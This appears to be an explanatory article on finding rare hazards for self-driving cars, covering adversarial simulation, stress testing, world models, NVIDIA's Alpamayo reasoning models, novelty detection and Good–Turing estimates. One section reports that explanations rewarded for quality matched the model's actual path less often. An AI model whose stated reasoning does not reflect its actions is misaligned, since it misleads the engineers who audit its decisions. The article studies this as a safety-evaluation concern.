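A formula can solve this example, but developers have to run real driving software to see how it behaves. A search that always follows worsening results can settle on one dangerous region and miss another. Bayesian optimisation reduces that risk. It fits a curve to the results so far and estimates how uncertain the curve is between them, then picks the next trial where the curve predicts danger or the uncertainty is large.

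*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation to find the most dangerous moment for a pedestrian to start crossing. It ran 60 rounds of the search for each of 100 simulated pedestrians, who differed in perception, decision-making and movement. The score was the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it, and anything below 1.5 seconds counted as critical. Unsafe encounters occurred only with certain pedestrians under certain conditions, so a test with one average pedestrian could easily have missed them. The car used a basic controller from the CARLA simulator that doesn't actively give way, so the results don't indicate how a commercial system would perform.

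### Finding the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour. A search can always produce a collision by making a pedestrian leap in front of the car at the last moment, but a developer learns very little from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method and applies it to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

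Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the search algorithm chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensors. The simulator moves everyone forward, lets the driving software respond and returns a reward:

- 0 if the car has hit the pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) if the run continues, where M measures how far the chosen behaviour is from what the pedestrian model expects
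- −10,000 − 1,000D if the run ends without a collision, where D is the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The large final penalty for runs without a collision makes any collision score higher than none, and the distance term guides early attempts closer to one. Among runs that end in a collision, the one with the most ordinary behaviour gets the highest total reward. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, repeating the run many times and shifting towards the choices that led to more reward.

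In one test, the pedestrian began a few metres from the road and walked towards it almost normally. The car hit the pedestrian because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues already knew about this weakness, so the test shows that the method can find a real flaw, but not that it can find an unexpected one. Their neural-network version needed about 800,000 simulator steps in this test, compared with 1.85 million for an older tree search. With two pedestrians the difference was much larger, about 1 million steps against 1.6 billion.

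In the other two tests, the collision was the pedestrian's fault, and Koren and colleagues concede that this gives the designer no idea what to improve. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame, such as the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A collision's estimated likelihood also depends on the pedestrian model. Their model assumes that people on average hold a steady course, so a child's sudden sprint counts as very unlikely, even outside a school. A developer who used this model to look for likely failures could overlook the running child.

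The first version of adaptive stress testing needed a separate search for each starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a single search algorithm to cover many of them, which makes it practical to vary where the pedestrian starts.

Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which makes it well suited to catching regressions. In August 2025, for example, Waymo could have searched for scenes in which its new release kept driving but the previous one stopped. That search might have found the scenes with stopped school buses.

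### Estimating how often a car would fail

A developer who finds a collision in simulation still doesn't know how often the car would have one in ordinary traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated road users to test a car much faster than natural traffic would, without biasing the estimated collision rate.

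Simulations that make dangerous events more common usually avoid bias by giving each one less weight. Suppose a child runs out once in 10,000 trips, and the simulator raises this to once in 10. Each collision with the child then counts as a thousandth of a collision. If the car hits the child 5 times in 1,000 simulated trips, the estimate is 5 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 5 collisions per million trips. At the natural rate, it would take about a million simulated trips to produce 5 collisions.

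Training simulated road users to create danger at the right moments is hard because at most moments nothing they do could cause a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment that remains. On a poster about the 2023 work, Liu, one of the researchers, put the gain at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The team also drove a car running open-source software on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality.

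The method is impressively fast, but its estimate depends on the assumed rate at which children run into the road. If that rate is set at once in 10,000 trips but children near schools actually run out once in 1,000, the true collision rate there is ten times the estimate. The method also measures only the dangers included in its traffic model.

### Waymo's World Model

Many simulators replay or rearrange what a company's own cars have recorded. A driving world model is a learned model that generates ways a traffic scene could unfold, often with the sensor data the car would receive. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's new world model can simulate situations its fleet has never directly observed.

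According to *The Waymo World Model* (2026), Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the form its cars receive. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

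Engineers can change how the car drives in the model, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going where it actually gave way. This addresses the main weakness of the Tempe rerun, where the recording no longer matched the car's position once the new software braked. Engineers can also change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall, or ask for an invented scene. For a collision like the one in Santa Monica, they could take a recorded school queue, add a child between two vehicles and compare approaches at 10 and 17 mph.

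Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, an elephant, a lion, a truck facing the wrong way and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. They also include a car-sized tumbleweed, which would cover one item on Rodney Brooks's list, but none of the published examples shows a running child.

The claims about what these simulations achieve come from Waymo. The company calls them "hyper-realistic" and says its software masters complex situations in virtual worlds long before encountering them on the road, but it gives no failure rates from before and after simulation. One demonstration showed a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. About ten weeks later, a Waymo detected water on a 40 mph road and drove into it. The incident is not evidence against the model, because Waymo may not have used flood scenes to train or test that car's software, but it does show that being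 able to simulate a hazard does not ensure that the company's cars can handle it.

### Measuring the benefit of generated danger

In an independent study, *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined the simulated collisions of a planner called DiffusionDrive and found that it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them. They therefore left its detection software alone and retrained only the part that chooses a path.

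To find useful training scenes, the researchers made a copy of the planner that takes vehicle positions instead of camera images. This let them calculate how another vehicle should steer and accelerate to make a collision more likely. They also calculated an escape path for the car in each scene and discarded scenes where there was none. They turned 50 of the remaining scenes into realistic video and trained the planner to take the escape path. They repeated the process with a second planner, SparseDrive, and compared the results with those from training on other kinds of scenes. The table gives the share of test scenarios that ended in a collision.

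| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses, aimed at neither planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks designed for this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Fifty well-chosen scenes roughly halved the collisions. DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when the scenes came from a search against SparseDrive, so developers may need new scenes for each planner, and perhaps for each major release. The test scenarios were also simulated, though with a different rendering method, and the generated scenes contained no pedestrians. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which edits ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes, reports that SparseDrive's collision rate fell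 from 52.7% to 28.2% on the same benchmark. Only the changes within each study are informative, because the two studies start from very different rates for the same planner.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, came closer to testing on real events. Their generator, COSTER, starts from a plausible collision between two vehicles and works backwards to how the second vehicle got there. They trained driving software in simulation and tested it on recordings of real traffic, replayed in a simulator. In the recordings rated most dangerous, software trained only on real scenarios collided in 32% of cases, and software trained with COSTER's scenes in 22%. Scenes from an earlier generator, Adv-BMT, raised the rate to 38%, so training with generated scenes can also make software less safe. In ordinary recordings kept out of training,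 COSTER's scenes cut the collision rate from 17% to 15%.

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took videos of real rare events, such as work zones and animals on the road, and generated the side views that a single front camera doesn't record, so that a driving model could train on them. In simulations reconstructed from rare events, the original model had a collision rate of 58.8%, and the model trained with the generated views had no collisions. But extra training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives had already cut the rate to 11.1%. The percentages look as if they come from about 18 simulations per model, so the generated views may have prevented only two more collisions.

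The largest improvement is in detection. *M4World* (2026) describes trucks carrying large trees, which its developers had seen in fewer than five clips from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They added 500 generated clips of such trucks to 50,000 real clips, and their detector went from finding 1.0% of the trucks to finding 69.7%. Detection of other objects hardly changed. With so few real clips of the trucks available, the test trucks may have closely resembled the ones used to adapt the generator. Detecting the truck also doesn't ensure that the car drives well around it, as DiffusionDrive's collisions show.

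*Drive&Gen* (2025) tested a planner on real recordings of rain and night driving. Training on both generated and real video brought its planned paths closer to the recorded ones in rain, and also at night when it planned three or five seconds ahead. Closeness to a recorded path is only a rough guide to safety, because a scene may have several safe paths. Together, the studies give good reason to think that generated scenes can fix known weaknesses, but none of the results cover collisions on real roads or running children.

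### Realistic movement

A search for collisions favours any pedestrian behaviour that causes them, including behaviour no real person would show. Wang, Dogar and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained "suicidal" pedestrians to run into cars. They argue that tuning a car against exaggerated behaviour can make it too cautious around real people. The standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator is too simple, because it follows a path to its destination with basic avoidance and doesn't model the decision whether to cross.

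Researchers are building more realistic simulated pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a pedestrian model with limits on how well it perceives, how often it makes decisions and how it moves. The model reproduces ten documented features of how people cross roads, and has fewer collisions than the pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), Pu, Xie and colleagues combined real-world data with training in CARLA. Their simulated pedestrians gave way more often when vehicles were closer or faster, as real pedestrians do.

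Developers can also check realism statistically. Kim and Choi compared the accelerations of generated vehicles with those in real recordings and found that COSTER's vehicles were much closer to the recordings than Adv-BMT's. Adv-BMT's vehicles left the road in 62.3% of cases, compared with 10.2% for COSTER's. Software trained on Adv-BMT's scenes also collided more, so this kind of check seems to identify harmful training data.

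A realism check would be harder to use for simulated children. A four-year-old who sprints into the road moves very differently from the average pedestrian, so a check based on pedestrians in general could reject a realistic simulated child and accept one that walks like a small adult. A useful check needs recordings of children, and developers have few of them.

### Corrections that work only in the simulator

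A developer can also train a car to pass the simulation without making the car safer. Suppose the generator produces a faint flicker at the edge of a van just before a child emerges. The software could learn to brake for the flicker. Since real vans don't flicker, the car could avoid every simulated child and still hit a real one.

The near-miss scenes in Seyam and colleagues' comparison illustrate a milder version of this problem. They came from Challenger, a method that also has its own test. Training on them cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate in that test from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any training data, but didn't help in the other simulator. A developer who relied on Challenger's test alone would therefore have chosen the wrong training data. Challenger's test doesn't let the car's decisions change what happens next, which may explain much of the difference.

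One remedy is to train on road recordings as well. Seyam and colleagues mixed generated scenes with ordinary recorded driving. Generated scenes made up about 13.6% of the training samples, and both planners still drove about as safely in ordinary recorded scenes as before. *SimScale* (2025) found that training on simulated and real data together made several planners more robust. But the recordings mainly keep ordinary driving from getting worse. They contain too few children running in front of cars to do much to correct a badly simulated child.

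Developers can check the simulator against a real car on a test track. In the worked example, the simulated car hit the child at 14 mph when she emerged 4 metres ahead. On the track, developers could send out a motorized dummy at the same distance and speed as the child. If the real car hits the dummy at 17 mph, because it detected the dummy later or braked less sharply than the simulated car did, they should correct the simulator before changing the driving software.

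*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that better results on generated scenes may not reduce risk on real roads. It also notes that researchers still lack standard ways to measure how realistic such scenes are and how many rare situations they cover.

### Hazards outside the simulator's reach

A search in simulation can find an unknown hazard that is a new combination of familiar things, such as low sun, a stopped van, a ball and a child, as long as the simulator includes them all. But if the simulated child can only run straight across the road, no search will reveal that the car fails when she turns back halfway.

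Starting simulations from recorded scenes can impose a similar limit. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that many recorded scenes offer little chance of a meaningful encounter, however the other road users behave. They trained a model to generate realistic starting scenes that are more likely to become dangerous. Across 12 combinations of driving and traffic software, using these scenes substantially increased the number of collisions in which the tested car was at fault.

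A world model greatly extends what a simulator can show, but someone still has to request unusual scenes, such as one with an elephant. Some of the gaps in Waymo's record were outside the street scene. During the San Francisco power cut, the problem was that many cars requested help at once. On East Oltorf Street, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus. A simulator that generates one car's surroundings can't produce either failure unless developers also model the fleet and the people who assist it.

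Language models could suggest scenarios that engineers haven't considered. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) prompts large pretrained models to propose scenarios that are rare compared with a known set, and bases them on real scenes to make them more coherent. A model trained on a lot of text about children may well propose a child who runs back for a dropped toy. A parameter search could then look for the most dangerous moment for the child to run back.

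Developers could also find scenarios missing from their simulator in crash records. A police report might describe a child who got out of a car in a school queue and ran between two vehicles. Developers could then simulate that scenario before one of their own cars meets such a child. However, records of human drivers' crashes leave out most near misses, and they can't include mistakes that only an automated car would make, such as driving past a stopped school bus to get out of its way.

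## Driving models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Some developers are building general knowledge into the driving model, rather than simulating hazards one by one, so that one release can handle hazards nobody listed. When the chipmaker NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo driving models in January 2026, it claimed that they can "think through novel or rare scenarios step by step", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). If they can, the limits that the sceptic says rules and training data place on a release are much less restrictive.

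### How general knowledge could reach the brakes

A vision-language-action model starts as a general model trained on images and text. Developers then train it on driving, so that it turns camera images into a path for the car. Some versions also write a short explanation before producing the path.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the first Alpamayo model does this. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The main network combines these with the car's recent movement and any route instructions, and writes an explanation about 40 tokens long. A smaller network then produces a series of accelerations and curvatures, which define the car's path for about the next six seconds. The main network had been trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video before NVIDIA adapted it to driving, and only 24,700 of them focused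 on driving.

The model could recognize a ball even if none of the driving recordings showed one, because balls are common in ordinary photographs. It could connect the ball with a child because road-safety leaflets and news reports mention them together. It could then write that a child may follow and the car should slow down, and the driving recordings would have taught it what path goes with slowing down. Rodney Brooks thinks people rely on this kind of outside knowledge when they meet something odd on the road.

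The chain can break at several points. The ball may be too small to detect. At an image width of 448 pixels, the example given in *Alpamayo-R1*, a football 20 metres away would be about two pixels wide in the wide-angle camera and nine in the telephoto one. The model also receives only four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds, according to *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's summary page about the model family, which uses the model's new name, Alpamayo 1. A human driver would remember a ball that rolled under a parked car a second ago. The model's images would no longer show it, though the child may still be on her way.

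### What NVIDIA trained the model to explain

NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, then fine-tuned it on 700,000 short clips with written explanations. Software selected the clips by looking for 16 kinds of scenario, such as stopping for a traffic light, giving way to a pedestrian or passing roadworks, and NVIDIA balanced the number of clips of each kind. Most of the 16 are everyday events, so the model learned to explain common decisions and has to extend that skill to rare ones.

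Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations. Each explanation names a driving decision and its causes, which must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. This rule is sensible because labellers who could use the whole clip might attribute an early slowdown to a child who only came into view afterwards, and the model would learn to cite children it can't see.

The labels are less suited to hidden hazards. None of the 15 driving decisions on NVIDIA's list clearly covers slowing down because somebody *might* be there. "Yield" means giving way to specific road users, and "speed adaptation" is for curves, bumps and other features of the road. *Alpamayo-R1* reasonably criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious, which doesn't tell the car what to do. But a queue of cars outside a school calls for caution even when nobody is visible. A labeller could still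 record a ball as a cause, because the list of causes is open-ended.

### Scoring against a recording

Open-loop tests compare the model's path with what a human driver did in a recording. The usual measure lets the model propose six paths and counts only the best one:

error = the smallest value, over k = 1 to 6, of (1/T) Σ |pₖ(t) − q(t)|.

Here pₖ(t) is the car's position at step t on the kth path, q(t) is the recorded driver's position, and T is the number of steps. The measure is easy to calculate but poorly suited to hazards, because the error is zero even if five of the paths run into a child, as long as the sixth stops exactly as the recorded driver did.

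Scoring proposed paths by their distance from the recorded one can also penalize caution. Suppose the recorded driver passed a row of parked cars at 8 metres per second and no child appeared. If all six proposed paths immediately slow to 6 metres per second, the average error over six seconds is 6 metres.

In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the model's decision and gives the model the resulting view for its next decision, so errors can accumulate as they do on the road. *Alpamayo-R1* used 75 difficult 20-second scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real recordings.

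| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Open-loop error, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Closed-loop scenes where the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Closed-loop scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Closed-loop score, counting only the car's own fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

Reasoning helped more in difficult scenes, where it reduced the model's error by 13 centimetres. A third version of the model, which named its manoeuvres without explaining them, had an error of 0.928 metres in those scenes. So about half of the improvement came from naming the manoeuvre, and the rest from explaining it.

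The closed-loop results are good evidence that reasoning kept the car on the road, but they provide very little evidence about collisions. The one-point drop in close encounters is less than one scene in 75, and the score for incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed. NVIDIA's summary page gives a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper's results, 35% is the reduction in leaving the road, and close encounters fell by 25%.

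The other road users in these 75 scenes also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. A simulated child would run out at the recorded moment and couldn't hesitate in response to an approaching car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a later training system in which the traffic's behavior is learned and reacts to the car. It also announces a public contest that measures how long a model can drive in closed loop without an at-fault incident.

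### The 2026 models

NVIDIA released two larger updates in 2026. The closed-loop score is the average distance in kilometres between incidents, if NVIDIA still uses the paper's definition.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Driving video | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours | 115,000 hours |
| Open-loop error, difficult scenes | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
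| Closed-loop score | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Most of the improvement came with version 1.5, which is the same size as its predecessor and learned from the same amount of video. NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning and let it use navigation guidance. Tripling the model's size and adding 35,000 hours of video then cut the open-loop error by half a centimetre, while the gain in the closed-loop score was within the margins of error. All three versions write explanations, so the comparison can't show how much the explanations contribute.

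The results also don't measure performance around children separately. NVIDIA's model documentation, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists pedestrian interactions among the difficult cases in the evaluation data, but the average error combines them with cut-ins, complex junctions and bad weather.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, outscored the driving specialist Alpamayo 2 Super by 0.502 to 0.433 on NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about rare scenes. This is some of the better evidence for broad training. But the benchmark scores written reasoning, and a model that explains a scene well may still choose a poor path through it.

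### How developers collect rare scenes

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduces a public dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, that show situations occurring less than 0.03% of the time. Human raters judged possible paths for these scenes, and a model scores well if its path is close to ones they preferred. This is fairer to a cautious model than comparison with a single recorded drive, because raters can approve of slowing down even if the recorded driver didn't. The test is still open-loop, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed the model's path.

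A reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset. *Alpamayo-R1* cites the win as a demonstration that reasoning models excel in rare scenes. The win is encouraging, but Poutine was also trained with reinforcement learning, and contest entries differ in many other ways. Running Poutine with and without its written reasoning would better test what the reasoning adds.

Newer collections are larger. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing datasets give models too little practice in reasoning about rare scenes, and they offer a new dataset and benchmark. Motional, a driverless-car company that worked on it with the University of California, Los Angeles, says people and models selected 20,000 clips from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips total 105 hours, about 1% of the recordings, and have 247,000 annotations.

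NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) tests models on scenes it calls "out-of-distribution", such as crowds of pedestrians, work zones and emergency scenes. NVIDIA also published 1,450 labelled clips from the same collection for training. The test clips are new to the model, but they show types of scene that NVIDIA had already identified.

NVIDIA describes the hardest situations as "difficult to anticipate and train for". A benchmark can contain such a situation only if a car recorded it and a person or program then recognized it as unusual. A queue outside a school where no child ran out would probably not be recognized as unusual.

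### Does the explanation control the path?

A model could write a good explanation but not base its path on it. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the network that produces the path receives both the images and the explanation, so it can produce a path from the images alone.

NVIDIA measured whether the driving model's explanations agree with its paths. Software translated each path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and checked them against the behaviour described in the explanation. A separate model graded the explanations from 0 to 5. NVIDIA then compared versions of the driving model trained with different rewards.

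| Training | Explanation grade | Agreement with the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Adding a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Adding a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Adding a reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations improved them but made them match the car's planned path less often. In one example from before the reward for agreement was added, the explanation was that the car should accelerate after a stop, but in the planned path it stayed stopped. Rewarding safe paths directly reduced close encounters the most, although the explanations got slightly worse.

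The final version's agreement of 0.83 means that about one explanation in six did not match the path, including those the software couldn't interpret. That is a high failure rate for text that NVIDIA hopes safety engineers will use to audit decisions. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the explanation caused the path, since the car might brake because of a shadow when the stated reason is a stop sign.

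Changing the model's written reasoning while keeping the images the same would test whether the reasoning affects how the car drives. In a scene with a ball, an engineer could replace "a child may follow" with "the road is clear". If the car still slows, something other than the sentence made it slow. The engineer could also add the warning to a scene with no ball or child and see whether the car brakes.

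Explanations can also be wrong about what is in the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that a model trained only by imitation may invent causes. In one example, such a model overlooked construction barriers and wrote that the car was not reacting to any obstacles. After reinforcement learning, the model mentioned the barriers and steered around them. The paper's overall grade for explanations doesn't show how often the model still invents or misses objects. Developers could count both kinds of error by comparing the objects named in the text with those that lidar and human labellers find.

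In another example, two pedestrians are about to finish crossing. The earlier model keeps waiting, while the improved one writes that the car accelerates once they have cleared the path. This is usually right and keeps traffic moving, but the learner on the housing estate reasoned the same way before the boy ran back after his ball.

### The time it takes to write

Writing an explanation delays the car's response. On a powerful graphics card, *Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path, compared with 29 without the explanation. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, a car travels about half a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The delay is worthwhile if the explanation makes the car slow down two seconds earlier, but when a child is already in the road, it only lengthens the stopping distance. An emergency braking system that doesn't wait for the text would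 avoid most of that delay.

The large Alpamayo models are meant to run in data centres and train smaller models for cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, presents one of these smaller models, the 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge. An AI-generated summary at the top of the post gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer. Reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation improved the model's driving by 48.9% over the best version trained without it, but this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning either.

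To save time, Alpamayo 2 Edge writes an explanation only when a scene requires one, so its training has to teach it to recognise those scenes. A construction site is an obvious candidate, but a quiet street with a small ball near the kerb may look routine, even though a child could run after the ball.

There is little public evidence from real roads. NVIDIA's test car drove in city traffic without human intervention, but the paper's example is a turn at a traffic light. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo around the end of the year or early in 2027.

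### Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

A car can slow down for unfamiliar scenes only if it can detect them. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, scores each scene by how much it differs from the training data. The car slows down when the score is high.

One common method uses the list of numbers, or features, with which a neural network summarizes a scene. Developers record the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature over the training data. If the features vary independently, the novelty score of a new scene with features z is

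D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)².

A scene scores zero if every feature is average, and unusual values raise the score. Another method trains several copies of a model and measures how much their outputs disagree. The copies learn to give similar answers for familiar scenes, but their answers may differ for scenes outside the training data.

These scores could help with an elephant or a child in a robot costume, but they are much less useful for a running child. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the network uses 100 independent features with bell-shaped distributions. Ordinary scenes then score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A girl runs into the road, and two of the features describe her height and speed. Her height is two standard deviations from the average pedestrian's and her speed is three, so these features add 2² + 3² = 13 to the score instead of the usual 2. If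 everything else is average, the scene scores 111, and about a fifth of ordinary scenes score higher.

Scoring each pedestrian separately can help. On those two features alone, only about 1 ordinary pedestrian in 670 would score as high as the girl. But the software can calculate this score only after it has detected her and measured her speed, when the car should be braking anyway. While she is behind the van, the visible scene is just a parked van, one of the most familiar sights in the data. If none of the training drives included a child following a ball, several copies of the model may also all predict that the car can keep its speed.

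A threshold low enough to catch subtle cases causes false alarms. If the car checks ten frames a second and flags the most unusual 1% of ordinary frames, it raises one flag every ten seconds on average. In practice, these flags would cluster because consecutive frames look alike, but the car would still often slow down for unusual lorries and lighting.

A novelty score does not measure danger. It would be high for a lorry carrying a carnival float, which is usually harmless, and low for children outside a school, where a car needs to take great care. A planner should therefore use the score to add caution where its predictions may be unreliable, and separately estimate the chance that a child will run out.

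### How much of the premise survives

Broad training weakens the sceptical argument. A vision-language-action model's training data include a vast amount of information that no driving engineer wrote down, so the argument's premise, though still true, gives little reason to expect that a particular hazard, such as a child following a ball, will be missing from the model.

The driving results show that written reasoning brings the car's path somewhat closer to a human driver's in difficult scenes and helps keep it on the road. This is a weaker claim than NVIDIA's, and it doesn't establish that the car anticipates a kind of hazard absent from its driving data. NVIDIA kept its test regions separate from its training regions, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering a street, but it may have seen many similar events elsewhere.

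Success on a rare-event benchmark has the same limitation. A model that handles every work zone and emergency scene in the test has shown that it can handle rare scenes of known kinds. Handling events that no recording car has met, or that nobody recognized as important, may require different knowledge, and the benchmark can't show whether the model has it. Developers also use such benchmarks to choose between models, so the model they choose may be better suited to the tested kinds of scenes than to other kinds.

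Developers could test the stronger claim by removing every clip with a ball from the driving data, training the model, and then rolling balls into its path in closed-loop simulation and on a test track. The car should slow down before any child is visible, but keep going when the ball is behind a tennis court fence. Developers could run the same test on a second model trained on the same driving data but without general pretraining. If only the first model slows, a fixed release has used general knowledge to anticipate a hazard absent from its driving data. Repeating the test with other categories, such as ice-cream vans, school queues and dropped toys, would show how often this happens.

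## Estimating how much remains unseen

Developers can test how a system handles a missing hazard by removing every ball from its training data, but they can't run this test for a hazard nobody has thought of. However, a fleet's log of past events provides some evidence of how many kinds of event it has yet to encounter, and statisticians have a simple way to use that evidence.

### Counting what happened once

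Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into kinds, such as "ball in the road" and "mattress falls off a truck". If 150 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log is about 150 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. With n events and n₁ kinds that occurred once, it is

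P(new kind) ≈ n₁/n.

The estimate works because any event in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. It would then have been new if its kind occurred only once in the log, which is true of 150 events. The next event should therefore have about a 150 in 10,000 chance of being new.

One example of a hazard is rarely enough to train or test a car, so developers may also want to know about kinds they have barely seen. Good and Turing's method also estimates the chance that the next event is of a kind seen exactly k times, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this with a threshold for how many examples of each situation a machine-learning system needs. Suppose that 60 kinds occurred twice and 40 occurred three times. Kinds with fewer than three examples, including those with none, then have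 a total probability of about (150 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 40) ÷ 10,000, or 3.9%.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, but driving violates both assumptions. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. If the log listed each signal as an event, n would rise to 17,000 and the estimate would fall to 0.9%, although the fleet had met only one power cut. The source changes with place and season, so a log from Phoenix doesn't cover the first icy morning in a northern city, and a log from July contains no school queues. If the log lists the car's failures instead of street events, new software also changes the source, because a release can fail in new ways on streets that haven't changed, as Waymo's did with school buses.

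The estimate also depends on how the developer divides events into kinds. If "pedestrian enters the road" is a single kind, it will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be low. If each kind also specifies the pedestrian's age, clothing and speed, and the weather, almost every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful definition, which counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. By this definition, a child on a scooter is a new kind only if handling her requires a new fix.

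Li and colleagues also address the decision when to stop testing. A developer who checks the estimate after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop on a lucky run. Their method avoids this by treating the tests as a series of bets. Take a candidate value u for the chance of a new failure. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and after each test multiplies it by

1 + λ(u − y),

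where y is 1 if the test produced a new failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is at least u, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the developer can rule out u with 95% confidence, however often anyone looked. With u at 1% and λ at 1, this takes about 300 tests in a row without a new failure. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, because the true chance falls as testing uncovers more failures.

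Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on records of AI coding agents. They also extended it to cases where the mix of tasks in testing differs from the mix in real use, but the developer must know how the two differ. This is hard to know for a car about to enter a new city. The method also estimates only how often new failures will occur, not how severe they will be, so a scratched bumper counts as much as an injured child.

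### A hundred hazards or a hundred thousand

Two cars can be equally dangerous today but differ greatly in how much safer the same number of fixes would make them. Suppose one has 100 unfixed hazards that each occur once per million miles, and the other has 100,000 that each occur once per billion miles. Both cars meet a hazard every 10,000 miles on average. If developers fix 100 hazards in each car, they remove all the danger from the first and 0.1% of it from the second.

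Koopman (2018) made this argument in slides for a NASA workshop, with rarer hazards and a billion miles of testing. The table uses his figures and adds the Good–Turing estimate each developer would get.

| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Each hazard occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Car meets some hazard every | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Hazardous events in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
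| Kinds of hazard met | All 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next is new | About 0% | About 99% |
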